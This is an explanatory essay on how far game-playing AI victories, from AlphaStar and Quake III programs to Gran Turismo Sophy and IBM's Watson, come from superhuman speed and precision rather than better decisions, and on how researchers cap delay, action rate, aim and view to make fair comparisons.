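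AlphaStar was under some pressure to manage its attention, because it needed about 110 milliseconds to see a frame and act on it, and it had to decide when to look again. It is harder to say whether it did this well. The evidence would be in its behaviour, such as whether it sent scouts when it knew little and changed its plan when they found something unexpected.

### Counting levels of skill

Another way to measure a game's size is to compare its players rather than analyze its rules. *Depth, balancing, and limits of the Elo model* (2015) defines the depth of a game as the length of the longest chain of players in which each beats the next at least 60% of the time. The chain is long for chess but short for tic-tac-toe, because everyone soon learns to play tic-tac-toe perfectly.

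Ratings allow a rough count. In chess, a 60% score corresponds to a lead of about 70 Elo points, and the best humans are rated a little above 2,800, so there is room for about 40 levels. For StarCraft II, Vinyals and colleagues give the probability of winning as approximately

Φ(rating difference / 568)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Φ reaches 0.6 at about 0.253, so one level is 0.253 × 568, or 144 points. Ratings go up to about 7,000, which leaves room for about 48 levels. The zero on each scale is arbitrary, so nobody should conclude that StarCraft II is deeper than chess. Still, the two counts are close together, and the gap between 10^50 and 10^1685 has left no visible mark on them.

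Counting levels also has problems. The 2015 paper points out that "who was born first" is an extremely deep game by the paper's definition, and that the depth of any game depends on which players are included. If every possible player is included, very weak players alone make Go absurdly deep. In the discussion *Fixing the arbitrariness of game depth*, a participant suggests a contest of height, which would have seven billion levels if height were measured accurately enough.

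Luck also distorts the count of levels, since upsets pull everyone's results towards 50%. *Luck, skill, and depth of competition in games and social hierarchies* (2023) estimates luck separately from the number of levels, and finds that measures which ignore luck may be significantly wrong. Longer contests reduce the effect of luck. A player who wins 60% of single games wins about 73% of best-of-nine matches, so treating the whole match as one game more than doubles the number of levels without requiring any harder thinking. StarCraft may gain levels this way, because luck averages out over the many small fights in a match.

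The height contest is the most serious problem for judging a machine, because it has many levels but involves no decisions. A contest in clicking speed would also have many levels, and the 48 levels of StarCraft II include any differences in players' manual skill.

*Game Complexity vs Strategic Depth* (Stephenson, Perez-Liebana and colleagues, 2019) discusses a measure aimed more directly at decisions. Lantz and colleagues proposed in 2017 that strategic depth is an objective property of a game, and that a deep game keeps producing new problems after many hours of play. *Modern Techniques for Ancient Games* (2021) explains Lantz and colleagues' idea of a strategy ladder, whose rungs are the strategies that a player can learn. A game is dull if one easy strategy wins it or if the useful strategies are all too hard to find. A good game has rungs at many heights, so a little more study always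 makes a player a little stronger. Nim has essentially one rung, the binary rule. Players can practise for years without much progress if they don't know the rule, and have nothing left to learn once they do.

Stephenson and colleagues doubt that the ladder depends on the game alone. They think a game may be deep for one player and shallow for another, and they ask, without answering, whether a measure should take response time into account. For StarCraft it probably should. If a program can control its soldiers so well that one early attack beats every opponent, its ladder ends there, while a person with ordinary hands still has to learn scouting, economy and defence.

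### Cycles

Ranking players on a ladder assumes that they can be put in order, but in many games A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. If a single quantity such as hand speed settled every game, the faster player would always win and there would be no such cycles. So where strong players do form cycles, their choice of plan probably matters.

Czarnecki and colleagues, most of them at DeepMind, propose that popular games share a shape like a spinning top. Height stands for strength, and width for the number of cycles among players of similar strength. The shape is widest in the middle and narrow at both ends, because there are many ways to play moderately well but few ways to play very well or to lose to everyone.

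"Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops" proves that the middle of the top, where strategies beat one another in cycles, is very wide. If each player can send the other *n* bits of information through harmless moves while either side could still win, the game contains a cycle of at least 2^*n* strategies. In the proof, each strategy has a number. A player first signals that number through its moves, reads the opponent's number, looks up in a table which of them should win, and plays to bring that about. Go allows at least 1,000 bits. The paper's figure for ten minutes of StarCraft is 36,000 bits, based on 60 small movements a second for 600 seconds. This figure is unrelated to the survey's 36,000 frames.

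Nobody would play these strategies, so the length of the longest cycle is another enormous number of little use. The number of cycles that remain among strong players matters more. To study this, Czarnecki and colleagues took about 1,000 programs per game, from very strong ones to ones that tried to lose, in small games such as Connect Four and Go on 3×3 and 4×4 boards. They found the mixture of programs that no other program could beat, set its members aside as the top group, and repeated this with the rest. The groups were largest at medium strength and got smaller towards the top.

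The same shape appears in games between people. *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess* (2021) finds it in games from two online chess servers, and *JiangJun* (2023) finds it in more than 10,000 games of Xiangqi (Chinese chess), with the strongest cycles at middle ratings. Cycles are therefore not unique to real-time games.

The evidence for StarCraft II is weaker. Czarnecki and colleagues used about 900 versions of AlphaStar, and they warn that their results may reflect how DeepMind trained these versions more than the game itself. DeepMind had trained some of them, called exploiters, only to find weaknesses in others. Vinyals and colleagues counted about 3,000,000 three-way cycles that included at least one exploiter, but only about 200 among the main versions. This is partly because the main versions were a minority. If they had been a tenth of the total, they would have formed about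 one in a thousand of the possible trios, so we would expect about 3,000 cycles among them. The much lower count suggests that the main versions mostly improved steadily, while the exploiters kept finding odd ways to beat particular opponents.

### How much of StarCraft is worth exploring

Some people who follow these matches suspect that StarCraft has fewer useful strategies than its size suggests. They think most players above a certain standard know the sensible plans, and the winner is whoever controls the decisive battle better or keeps up with more tasks at once. If they are right, a machine could not make the kind of deep strategic discoveries that AlphaGo's admirers believe it made in Go, and could reach the top only by executing better.

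Each race in StarCraft II has at least 30 types of unit and building, so an opening of 20 items has, in principle, 30^20, or about 10^29, possible sequences. The game's rules forbid most of these, and most of the rest lose quickly. When Vinyals and colleagues wanted a varied set of human strategies to test AlphaStar against, they chose 17. They weren't trying to list every good strategy, so 17 is not an estimate of the total, but it is closer than 10^29 to the number of strategies players talk about.

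The suspicion may still be wrong, because a game can look narrow when people have explored only part of it. Canaan and colleagues describe a case from backgammon. In the early 1990s TD-Gammon, a program that learned by playing against itself, played certain opening rolls more safely than experts then favoured. Later analysis proved the safer play right, and experts adopted it. If a StarCraft program found new plans that people could adopt and win with at their own speed, that would also show that people had explored only part of the game.

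Researchers could also train many programs separately and count how many distinct plans the strongest ones need to be unbeatable as a group. If the count stops growing after a few dozen programs, the useful space is probably small, at least for programs trained by that method. Another test would give all the programs the same speed limits and the same software for controlling units in battle, so that they differ only in how they choose their plans. If the best planners still beat the next best at least 60% of the time, and so on down a long chain, the game has a lot of strategy. If most of the levels disappear, the players had been separated mainly by execution.

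## Measuring how much speed and dexterity decide a game

Researchers can estimate how much speed and dexterity contribute to winning by comparing human players of different skill levels, measuring how well machines play when they act fast but decide badly, slowing down a strong machine, or cutting the thinking time in a game that needs almost no dexterity.

### What separates the leagues

StarCraft II sorts players into leagues by their results. Bronze, Silver, Gold and Platinum each hold a fifth of the players, Diamond holds 18% and Masters the top 2%. For *Video Game Telemetry as a Critical Tool* (2013), Thompson, Blair and colleagues collected one recorded game from each of 3,305 volunteers in these leagues and added 55 games by tournament professionals. They wanted to know how people become experts, and StarCraft II suited the study because it records every command.

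Thompson and colleagues calculated 15 measures from each recording, including actions per minute, the number of workers trained, the share of the map the player looked at, and the use of hotkeys (keyboard shortcuts for selecting units). Players spent about 87% of their time repeating a cycle in which they moved the view to a new place, gave a few commands and moved on. A Bronze player took about five seconds per cycle and a professional about half that, with roughly the same number of commands in each. The time between arriving at a place and giving the first command there, which they call "action latency", averaged 720 milliseconds across the sample.

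To find out which measures mattered, the researchers trained a program to predict which of two leagues a player belonged to, using only the measures. They chose leagues two steps apart because neighbouring leagues overlap too much. The program consisted of 1,000 decision trees that voted on each player. They then shuffled one measure at a time among the players, which made it useless, and recorded how much worse the program did. They also gave the program a column of random numbers, and counted a measure as important only if shuffling it made the program worse than shuffling the random column did.

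| Leagues compared | Correct | Correct by always guessing the larger group | Share of errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bronze and Gold | 82.3% | 77.8% | 20% |
| Silver and Platinum | 78.3% | 70.0% | 27% |
| Gold and Diamond | 79.0% | 59.3% | 48% |
| Platinum and Masters | 80.7% | 56.6% | 55% |
| Diamond and professional | 96.8% | 93.6% | 49% |
| Bronze and professional | 98.6% | 75.2% | 94% |

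The last column is calculated from the other two. Among the better players, predicting from the 15 measures gives about half as many errors as guessing, so the measures are quite informative about who is stronger.

The measures that matter change with the level of play. Action latency was the best or second-best predictor in the first four comparisons. Between Diamond players and professionals, it fell to fourth, behind actions per minute and two measures of hotkey use. Steady worker training helped to distinguish the lower leagues but not the top ones, probably because Diamond players already do it without thinking. Estimates of how much speed matters among beginners therefore don't carry over to a match between a machine and a champion.

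The table also doesn't show that execution decides half the game, because Thompson and colleagues chose their measures mainly to capture speed and attention. None of the 15 measures rates the quality of a plan, such as whether the player attacked at the right moment, so decisions had little chance to show up as important. Action latency is also partly mental, since a player who arrives at a battle has to understand it before giving an order. Thompson and colleagues think the measure reflects perception and decision-making. It also varies with the race a player chooses, according to *Robustness of performance during domain change in an esport*, so two equally good players may differ on it.

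The direction of cause is uncertain too. A player who has planned well has more bases and soldiers to command, which may raise his actions per minute. Thompson and colleagues acknowledge that a study of this kind can't identify causes. They suggest that researchers could use StarCraft II's modification tools to publish altered versions of the game and assign players to them at random. If one version delayed every command by a tenth of a second, for example, the change in win rates would show how much the delay matters at each skill level.

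### Fast machines that lose

In late October 2017, Sejong University in Seoul set four StarCraft bots against Song Byung-gu, a professional who had won the World Cyber Games ten years earlier. The bots were the university's own MJ bot, ZZZKBot from Australia, TSCMOO from Norway and Facebook's CherryPi (Lee, 2017, *AI still has long way to go*). Song beat MJ bot in about ten minutes and each of the others in less than six. The four games took him less than 27 minutes in total, according to *Humans Are Still Better Than AI at StarCraft* (Kim and Lee, 2017).

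The same report says that the Norwegian bot at one point completed 19,000 actions per minute, or about 13 per frame at 24 frames a second. The BBC's *Human trounces AI bots at StarCraft video game* puts the best human players at up to 600 actions per minute. Many of the bot's actions may have repeated orders that its units already had, so the number of effective actions was probably lower, and nobody reported how long the burst lasted. Even so, the bot was far faster than Song.

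Song thought that the bots made poor decisions in combat and played in a stereotyped way. He was more impressed by MJ bot, which prepared for his attacks and arranged its army systematically. But Kim Kyung-joong, who led the team that built it, said that it followed a script, couldn't make decisions during a game, and had lost most of its practice games against 20 people.

Four games are a small sample, since a player with an even chance in each would win all four about 6% of the time. The best bots' D+ ranking, which was below that of average amateurs, is better evidence that bots of this period were weak. Because the bots had superhuman control, their decisions must have been worse than those of the humans who shared that ranking.

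Kim Kyung-joong's group also ran a larger comparison, reported in *Performance Evaluation Gaps in a Real-Time Strategy Game* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2018). The group recruited 45 people, equally split among novices, intermediate players and experts, to play 270 games against 18 leading bots from the 2011 to 2015 competitions. After each game, the human player scored the bot on seven criteria. Micro was scored separately from decision-making, which covered only choices about when to advance or withdraw in battle.

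The researchers also had 15 of the bots play 9,450 games against one another. Most of the top places went to bots from 2015, and the winner was that year's version of TSCMOO, the bot that Song later beat. By that measure the bots were improving, but the people who played them saw little progress over the five years. Kim and colleagues conclude that contests between bots are a poor way to measure progress against humans. One possible reason is that a bot can rank highly by exploiting the weaknesses of other bots. IceBot, the best bot of 2014, won 87% of its games against bots from its own year but only 47% against those from other years.

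Speed alone was not enough to beat a strong player in 2017. These games don't show how much speed helped the bots, because nobody slowed them down to see whether they would lose sooner. Song guessed that people might start losing to programs within three or four years, and AlphaStar beat two professionals about 14 months later.

### Slowing down a strong machine

A more direct method is to take a machine that wins, make its execution worse and count how often it still wins. DeepMind did this with programs that played Capture the Flag in the shooting game Quake III Arena. Each of two teams tries to carry the other's flag back to its own base. Players can "tag" an opponent by shooting them, which sends the opponent back to base and makes them drop any flag they are carrying. The team with the most captures after five minutes wins. The programs saw the game from the same first-person view as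 people, though at a lower resolution, and learned from about 450,000 games on randomly generated maps.

Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2018), in *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning*, tested the programs in a tournament with 40 experienced players. Pairs of programs captured an average of 16 more flags per game than pairs of humans. In the tournament, humans beat two programs only when they had a program as a teammate.

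Some of this advantage was physical. When an opponent came into view at short range, the programs tried to tag them after 258 milliseconds on average, compared with 559 for humans. The programs succeeded in 80% of their attempts, and humans in 48%. Humans had the advantages of a sharper picture and finer controls. They made 17% of their tags at long range, compared with 0.5% for the programs.

In one test, Jaderberg and colleagues discarded some of the programs' successful tags at random, without letting them practise under the handicap. Against the game's own scripted bots at a middling level, the programs won about 100% of games with their normal aim and about 90% when their accuracy fell to 40%, slightly below human accuracy. The researchers conclude that accuracy is only one factor in the programs' success.

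The drop in win rate from 100% to 90% may be larger than it looks. On the Elo scale, a player who wins 99% of games is about 800 points ahead of the opponent, while one who wins 90% is about 380 ahead, so the drop could amount to a loss of about 400 rating points. The flag counts also suggest that aim mattered a lot. With human accuracy, the programs won more often than humans did against the same bots, but by about the same number of flags.

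Discarding tags also made the programs slower to tag an opponent successfully. Average times of up to 375 milliseconds did not affect their win rate, but at 448 milliseconds it fell to 85%. Humans averaged 627 milliseconds, so this test never slowed the programs to human speed. However, the programs might have coped better if they had practised with the handicap.

In a later experiment, DeepMind trained new programs to play *Capture the Flag* while seeing everything 267 milliseconds late, or four of the programs' time steps (Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2019). If the new programs had otherwise behaved like the earlier ones, they would have tried to tag a new opponent after about 525 milliseconds, close to the human average. Strong human players won 21% of their games against the delayed programs, and intermediate players won 12%.

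The delay seems to have helped the humans, since no all-human pair had beaten two of the original programs in the tournament. The comparison is rough because the two experiments differed in other ways. The delayed programs still won most games. They tagged opponents about as often as people did, but captured, picked up and recovered flags more often. This is good evidence that they beat people by being in the right place and not just by shooting first. The delay didn't remove every physical advantage, since it didn't make the programs' movements less precise.

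Speed and dexterity aside, the programs had good general habits but did not adjust when an opponent exploited them. DeepMind let two professional games testers play as a team against the original programs on one complicated map. The testers drew maps of the routes the programs usually took and talked constantly to help each other avoid them. After six hours they were winning consistently. When the map changed every game, the testers won only 25% of games and drew 6.3%.

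Peter Wurman and colleagues at Sony ran a similar delay test on Gran Turismo Sophy, a program that beat champion players at the racing game Gran Turismo. *Outracing champion Gran Turismo drivers with deep reinforcement learning* (2022) estimates Sophy's reaction time at 23 to 30 milliseconds, against 200 to 250 for trained athletes. The team retrained Sophy with added delays of 100, 200 and 250 milliseconds and had it drive time trials, in which a car laps an otherwise empty track. With each delay, it still lapped faster than the best human.

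So Sophy's speed on an empty track did not come from its reaction time. This is not very surprising, because nothing unexpected happens there, and a driver who knows the course can steer early to make up for a known delay. Another car's sudden braking is harder to anticipate, so a delay might matter more in a real race. The test also didn't change how steadily Sophy steered and used the pedals. A fast lap depends heavily on that steadiness, so Sophy's margin may still have come mostly from execution.

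### Taking away time to think

Researchers can use chess to study thinking speed almost without hand speed. In blitz, each player has about five minutes for the whole game instead of a couple of hours. Moving the pieces and pressing the clock quickly matters in the last few seconds, but for most of the game players are short of time to think.

In *The Effects of Speed on Skilled Chess Performance* (2004), Bruce Burns analysed results from blitz tournaments, where players have less than 5% of the normal time. He reasoned that if chess skill consists mostly of searching through possible moves, blitz should change the usual ranking of players, because it leaves little time to search. If skill consists mostly of recognising familiar patterns, which takes very little time, the same people should win. He found that performance in blitz accounted for up to 81% of the variation in players' ordinary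 ratings (a correlation of 0.9).

This supports the StarCraft players who say that quick play is a kind of thinking. Strong chess players see good moves fast, and their hands contribute hardly anything. But Burns measured whether the same people do best, which can happen even if everyone plays much worse. Christopher Chabris and Eliot Hearst used a chess program to compare grandmasters' games at different speeds. They found more and larger mistakes in the faster games, so even the best players in the world benefit from extra time.

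Burns's finding applies to people, who vary in a fairly narrow range and whose fast and slow skills develop together. A machine could have fast skill without slow skill. It might choose adequate moves in a thousandth of a second and gain almost nothing from another hour. Such a program would do much better against humans at blitz than in slow games, and the gap between the two results would show how much its success depended on speed. Slowing StarCraft down for both sides would test a StarCraft program in the same way, because the human would have more time to think and click.

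Jeopardy!, an American television quiz, adds a small physical task to a game of knowledge. The first contestant to press a buzzer gets to respond. The buzzers work only once the host has finished reading the clue, and anyone who presses early is locked out for a fraction of a second. In 2011 Watson, a question-answering system built by IBM, played a two-game match against Ken Jennings and Brad Rutter, two of the show's most successful champions. Watson won with $77,147, against $24,000 for Jennings and $21,600 for Rutter.

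Jennings wrote afterwards in *Slate* that the buzzer matters most on the show, because nearly all the contestants know nearly all the answers. Watson could press at the right instant every time, and human reflexes could not compete. IBM's researchers pointed out that Watson had to press a physical button like everyone else, and that it waited for an electronic signal that the buzzers were live, while a skilled human anticipates that moment by listening to the host's voice. Watson also had to find an answer with high enough confidence before it pressed.

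Both accounts can be true. A human with perfect anticipation could beat Watson on a given clue, but Watson was much more consistent. How much this advantage matters depends on how often the contestants know the same answers. Suppose three contestants each know the answers to 90 of 100 clues. If they are equally quick, each answers about 33. If one always presses first, that contestant answers 90 and the other two answer about five each.

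Each game of Jeopardy! ends with a round that doesn't use the buzzer, in which all the contestants write down an answer to the same clue. Jennings and Rutter were right in both games, while Watson missed the first clue, answering "Toronto" to a question about American cities. Two clues are too few to compare the players' knowledge, but a longer match played entirely this way would have done so directly. Even with a buzzer advantage, Watson's win was not trivial, because a machine that buzzed perfectly but didn't know the answers would have lost all its money.

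### Why there is no single percentage

None of these methods can neatly divide a win between execution and decisions, because a player's speed affects which decisions are good, as with kiting. Digital Trends quotes Song as saying after his match that professionals start a fight only when their army and their unit control give them a chance of winning. Thompson and colleagues saw signs of the same effect in their data, where players in the lowest leagues seemed to avoid units and abilities that need delicate targeting, perhaps because they could not have used them well.

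A small example with invented numbers shows how this makes the arithmetic wrong. Suppose a player can either defend and build up his economy or attack in two places at once, and his chances of winning against a certain opponent are as follows:

| | Defend and build | Attack in two places |
|---|---|---|
| Slow hands | 50% | 30% |
| Fast hands | 60% | 80% |

Suppose a sensible player with slow hands defends and wins 50% of his games, but with fast hands he attacks and wins 80%. We can't tell from these win rates alone how much of the 30-percentage-point gain comes from speed, because his strategy changed too.

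If he gets faster first and keeps his old plan, he goes from 50% to 60%, and changing the plan adds another 20 points, so speed accounts for a third of the gain. If he changes the plan first, he drops from 50% to 30%, and getting faster then adds 50 points, which is more than the whole gain. Averaging the two answers would credit speed with all 30 points, but that is a rule for dividing credit and adds no information about the game. One could argue that the plan deserves credit too, since speed without it would have added only 10 points.

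For the same reason, it matters whether researchers let a slowed machine practise. A machine that hasn't practised at the slower speed keeps using tactics that relied on being fast, such as attacking in two places at once, so its results may make speed look more important than it is. If it is allowed to practise, the test measures how well it can play at human speed, rather than how much its original wins depended on being fast. These two questions can have very different answers.

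To judge a win, a reader therefore needs to ask a narrower question, such as how often the machine would beat the same opponents after adapting to a 250-millisecond delay and a human rate of actions, rather than what percentage of the win came from speed. Researchers can answer that narrower question by experiment, as DeepMind did in part when it tested AlphaStar under several action caps.

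## Setting limits on a machine's speed, precision and view

Before researchers can test how a machine would do with human hands and eyes, they have to choose the limits. Canaan and colleagues list seven dimensions on which a contest between a person and a machine can be fair or unfair:

- Input: do both players get the same information in the same form, such as pixels on a screen?
- Output: do both have the same actions, reaction speed and precision?
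- Experience: have both spent the same time on this game and similar ones?
- Knowledge: could both use what others have worked out, such as opening books?
- Compute: do both have the same computing power, however one measures that in a brain?
- Psychology: do fear, joy and fatigue affect both?
- Common sense: do both know things from outside the game, such as that dragons are dangerous?

A machine that matched people on all seven would need a human body and a human past. Canaan and colleagues accept this and conclude that a completely fair contest needs an opponent "essentially equivalent to a flesh and blood human". They don't think this makes machines' wins meaningless.

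Human sports don't require complete fairness. They regulate input and output, for example with weight classes and drug bans, but treat better knowledge, deeper calculation and steadier nerves as part of a player's skill. To support a claim that a machine made better decisions, researchers can similarly limit its input and output. They can leave its experience and knowledge unrestricted but report them, so that readers can judge its general intelligence.

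The limits also change the problem the machine has to solve. *AlphaStar* (Choi, 2020), a thesis by one of the program's lead developers, gives the example of chess. With no time limit, chess becomes a much simpler problem of brute-force search, and with a limit of one microsecond it becomes a problem of writing fast code, with hardly any room for planning.

### Delay

The simplest way to slow a machine's reactions is to hold back each action for a fixed time. In Super Smash Bros. Melee, a fighting game that runs at 60 frames a second, this delay also makes the game harder to play. *Beating the World's Best at Super Smash Bros. with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2017) describes programs that reacted in 33 milliseconds, compared with over 200 for people, and identifies this speed as the main criticism of them. In *At Human Speed* (2018), Firoiu, Ju and Tenenbaum then put a queue between a program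 and the game. Each action the program chooses joins the back of the queue, and the game carries out the one at the front. If the queue holds *d* actions, the program's choice takes effect *d* steps later.

When a program's actions are delayed, the situation has changed by the time they take effect. The program may choose a kick because its opponent is within reach, but the opponent may have jumped away before the kick starts. Each Melee character can be in any of more than 300 animation states, such as running, jumping or stunned, and the right action depends heavily on its current state. Standard learning methods did much worse as the delay grew, both in Melee and in most of the six Atari games that Firoiu and colleagues tried.

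A program could in principle learn a separate response for every combination of situation and queue. With 30 possible actions and a queue of six, though, each situation would come with 30^6, or 729 million, possible queues. Firoiu and colleagues instead trained a model, *P*, to predict the next situation from the current one and an action. The program knows which actions are in the queue because it chose them, so it can apply the model repeatedly:

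predicted situation after 1 step = *P*(current situation, first action in the queue)

predicted situation after 2 steps = *P*(predicted situation after 1 step, second action in the queue)

After *d* steps, the machine has estimated the situation in which its new action will take effect, and it chooses an action for that situation. Experiments on vision suggest that people do something similar, since we see moving objects slightly ahead of where our eyes last registered them. This helps explain how someone with slow reactions can return a tennis serve.

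Firoiu and colleagues tested the method against Professor Pro, the top British player, ranked 41st in the world. With a delay of about 200 milliseconds, a program without prediction lost all six games, while one with prediction won three and lost five. At about 233 milliseconds, the predicting program won two and lost five. With so few games, the predicting program would have taken all three wins at the shorter delay about 15% of the time even if prediction made no difference. Games between programs are better evidence, because the program that predicted the whole delay clearly outscored those that predicted half of it or none.

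A delay therefore tests how well a machine anticipates, which is arguably part of deciding well, but it can also penalise a machine for slow software. When Firoiu and colleagues lengthened the delay to about 300 milliseconds, the repeated predictions took so long that the program could no longer keep up with the game.

A fixed delay leaves the machine with another advantage, because its reaction time never varies. Suppose an attack lands 250 milliseconds after it becomes visible. A machine that always takes 230 milliseconds blocks every such attack. A person who also averages 230 milliseconds, with a standard deviation of 40, blocks only about 69% of them. This may partly explain why OpenAI's Dota 2 programs seemed to interrupt spells in ways people couldn't, even though the programs' reaction time was nominally human.

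Simmons, De Ath and Everson (2026), in *Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control*, use random delays instead. They wanted simulated partners that would prepare other programs to cooperate with people, and they tried the method in a version of Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft. Their partners have three delays, which they draw afresh for each new key press:

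- a processing delay, averaging between 80 and 110 milliseconds, so that the partner sees an old picture of the game
- a motor delay of around 70 milliseconds before the press takes effect
- a recovery period, averaging between 120 and 150 milliseconds, before it can start another action

The delays come from a skewed distribution, so the partners are occasionally very late, as people are when their attention slips. Each press lasts at least 80 milliseconds. The partners' network has memory, which lets them infer what they haven't yet seen. The method removes the perfect regularity of a fixed delay, but Simmons and colleagues report only preliminary evidence that these partners play more like people.

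### The same delay with different styles

Even a realistic average delay doesn't show how much physical advantage a program still has. Oh, Rho and colleagues built programs for one-on-one duels in Blade & Soul, an online role-playing game (*Creating Pro-Level AI for a Real-Time Fighting Game Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2019). They delayed the programs' decisions by 230 milliseconds on average, to match the reaction time of professional players. Humans and programs also used the same class of character with the same skills.

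Oh and colleagues trained programs to play in three styles by changing their rewards. All the programs gained 10 points for a win and lost 10 for a defeat. They also gained points for damage they dealt and lost points for damage they took. The aggressive program lost 0.008 points for every tenth of a second, which adds up to 14.4 points over a full three-minute duel, and it lost points for keeping its distance. The defensive program had neither penalty, and its rewards gave more weight to its own health than to its opponent's. The balanced program's rewards were in between.

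| Opponent | Aggressive | Balanced | Defensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professional 1 | 5–1 | 2–1 | 1–2 |
| Professional 2 | 4–0 | 2–4 | 4–1 |
| Three professionals at the 2018 world championship | 2–0 | 1–2 | 0–2 |
| Total | 11–1 | 5–7 | 5–5 |

The programs won 21 of their 34 games (62%), but their whole margin came from the aggressive program, which won 11 of its 12. The other two together won 10 and lost 12. If style had made no difference and the 21 wins had fallen at random among the 34 games, the aggressive program would have won at least 11 of its games less than 1% of the time. This calculation is rough because the first two professionals chose how many games to play against each style.

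The aggressive program's results against other programs suggest that it didn't make better decisions than the balanced and defensive ones. Each of the three programs played 1,000 games against a program that Oh and colleagues had trained without style rewards. The aggressive program won 59.5%, slightly fewer than the balanced one (63.8%) and the defensive one (63.2%). So its style was especially effective against people. After the first games, the researchers learned from an interview that human players often need a break between fights, which the aggressive program never gave them.

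The 11–1 score is therefore poor evidence of better decisions, even though the program had a human reaction time. Constant attack is a good plan for a player who doesn't tire, and the delay didn't limit the program's stamina. The professionals might also have learned to counter constant attacks with more practice. If Oh and colleagues had tested only the balanced program, they would have reported a 5–7 loss under the same delay, so judging decision quality from a program's score requires considering how its style interacts with the limits.

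### Rate

Researchers can cap a machine's rate of actions, but capping the average isn't enough. Suppose a StarCraft program may take at most 25 actions in any five seconds, an average of 300 a minute. A very fast human can keep up that pace for several minutes. But the program can use all 25 actions in one second and then wait for four. During that second it acts at a rate of 1,500 a minute, which may be enough to save a dozen units in a battle. The rule is even weaker if the count resets every five seconds, because the program can then take 25 actions just before the reset and 25 just after it.

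Limits on a machine's speed have to cover several time windows at once, because a one-second cap isn't enough by itself. A cap of five actions per second forbids the bursts of 600 a minute that professionals achieve, but a cap of ten lets the machine keep up 600 a minute for the whole match.

Suppose the best humans can make ten actions a second for five seconds, but only five a second for the rest of a minute. Their largest possible totals are:

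| Window | Human maximum | How long a machine could act ten times a second |
|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 10 | all match |
| 15 seconds | 50 + 50 = 100 | 10 seconds |
| 60 seconds | 50 + 275 = 325 | 32.5 seconds |

The last column assumes that the machine also obeys the one-second cap. With only the one-second and one-minute caps, the machine could act at top speed for over half a minute, much longer than a human burst. Adding the 15-second cap cuts this to ten seconds, and adding caps over other lengths of time would bring the machine closer to the human pattern.

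The caps also depend on what counts as an action. If a human makes 300 actions a minute and a third of them are redundant, a machine with the same allowance and no redundant actions can give 50% more useful orders. It is therefore better to cap effective actions per minute (EPM). Even an EPM cap isn't enough if the human figures come from the wrong part of the match. MaNa's peak came in the quiet opening minutes, so it is a poor guide to how many soldiers he could control in a fight.

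Researchers should count actions in combat separately. They could take recordings of professionals, select the effective commands given to units within range of an enemy, and use only those commands to set a cap for each time window. They should also count aimed clicks separately from repeated key presses, which are much easier.

### Precision and view

Programs often receive a list of units instead of a picture, which can be a large advantage. Canaan and colleagues note that OpenAI's Dota 2 programs could read the remaining health and attack strength of every unit in sight, while a human has to click on the units one by one. A program given the screen pixels instead has to find the units itself, but it can still measure the distance between two objects much more accurately than a person can. In an unfamiliar game, however, a person may immediately recognise a coin, a spider and a fire and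 guess what to do about each.

Canaan and colleagues oppose requiring all research to use pixel input, because researchers would then have to solve computer vision before making progress on games. Their objection is reasonable for research on planning. For judging a win, giving the machine a list of units is a problem only to the extent that the list includes things a human couldn't have noticed in time.

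A camera interface shows the machine only about one screen of the map in detail, and moving the camera uses up some of its actions. This limit is less effective if the machine can move the camera ten times a second and take in everything on each screen immediately. Human sight is sharp only near the centre, and even the professionals in Thompson and colleagues' recordings spent a couple of seconds on each view. Researchers could therefore set a minimum time for each view, or hide small details except near the point where the machine is looking. Simmons and colleagues make their partners notice a change in speed only once it reaches between 7% and 11%, and a change in angle only once it reaches between 4.5% and 8%, with separate rules for very small values.

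With direct commands, a program can order an attack on a particular soldier by its identifier and never miss. The usual alternative is a simulated mouse, which makes the program choose a point on the screen. A program with a mouse could still aim as fast as one that uses identifiers if mouse inputs take no time. In *GTAGym* (2026), a test environment for game-playing programs, mouse inputs have no duration and don't advance the simulated clock.

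To impose a human cost, researchers could use Fitts's law, a formula from psychology for how long people take to point at something:

time = *a* + *b* × log2(distance / width of target + 1)

The constants *a* and *b* come from measurements of people. If both were 0.1 seconds, a target 20 pixels wide and 700 pixels away would take 0.1 + 0.1 × log2(36), or about 0.62 seconds. The machine could then make at most about 97 such clicks a minute, even if its action cap allowed more. The simulated mouse should also miss sometimes, especially when the machine moves it quickly.

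Commenters on Korzekwa's article about AlphaStar suggested making the program control a mouse with momentum, which it would have to push as an arm does. That might also remove some of the odd movements that unrestricted programs learn. *Playstyle and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes programs that shake the camera rapidly or keep making tiny adjustments in first-person games, which would make a human player dizzy or tired.

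Researchers can also make aiming easier for the person instead of limiting the machine's precision. *Augmenting Human Performance with an XR Agent Learning from Online Behavior* (2026) uses a shooting game in which bullets curve towards nearby ships, so a miss is more likely to come from a bad decision than from poor aim. The gun also takes a second to recharge, which stops players from firing without thinking. Similar help in StarCraft would reduce the machine's advantage in precision, but any win would be in a different game from the one professionals practise.

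Świechowski and Ślęzak (2025), in *The Many Challenges of Human-Like Agents in Virtual Game Environments*, review 54 papers on making programs behave like people. Besides delays and limited sight, they describe programs with imperfect hearing, forgetfulness, mistakes in carrying out actions, tiredness, and confusion when many enemies suddenly appear. They warn that taking away programs' pixel-perfect aim often makes them much weaker, and sometimes makes them look incompetent. This suggests that much of those programs' strength came from their aim, although some might recover with practice.

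Requiring a program to behave like a person is stricter than requiring it to have human limits. Świechowski and Ślęzak trained a neural network to tell people from programs in Tactical Troops, a turn-based game. It identified 81% of the human players, and 87% of the players it labelled human were human. Reaction time is unlikely to have revealed which players were programs, since players take turns. A program may therefore seem inhuman because of its choices, and there is no reason to make those choices more human when the aim is to find out whether the program chooses better than people.

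### Limits below human level

In a comment on Korzekwa's article, a former semi-professional player objected that the demands for limits never end. If researchers find a fair rate of actions, critics can complain about the program's perfect precision. If the program gets a virtual mouse, they can complain that human eyes can't take in the whole screen at once. He also thought that a program with human motor control would still make mostly the same "inhuman" moves, because it calculates so much faster than a person.

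A machine's physical limits can't be matched exactly to a person's. Researchers can measure how fast someone clicks on dots in a laboratory, but in a battle that person also has to recognise which soldier is in danger, so no single figure gives their physical speed in a game. One alternative is to set every limit clearly below the human level. If the machine wins despite reacting later, acting less often, aiming worse and seeing less than its opponent, none of those abilities can explain the win. Its decisions must have been better, at least on average over enough games.

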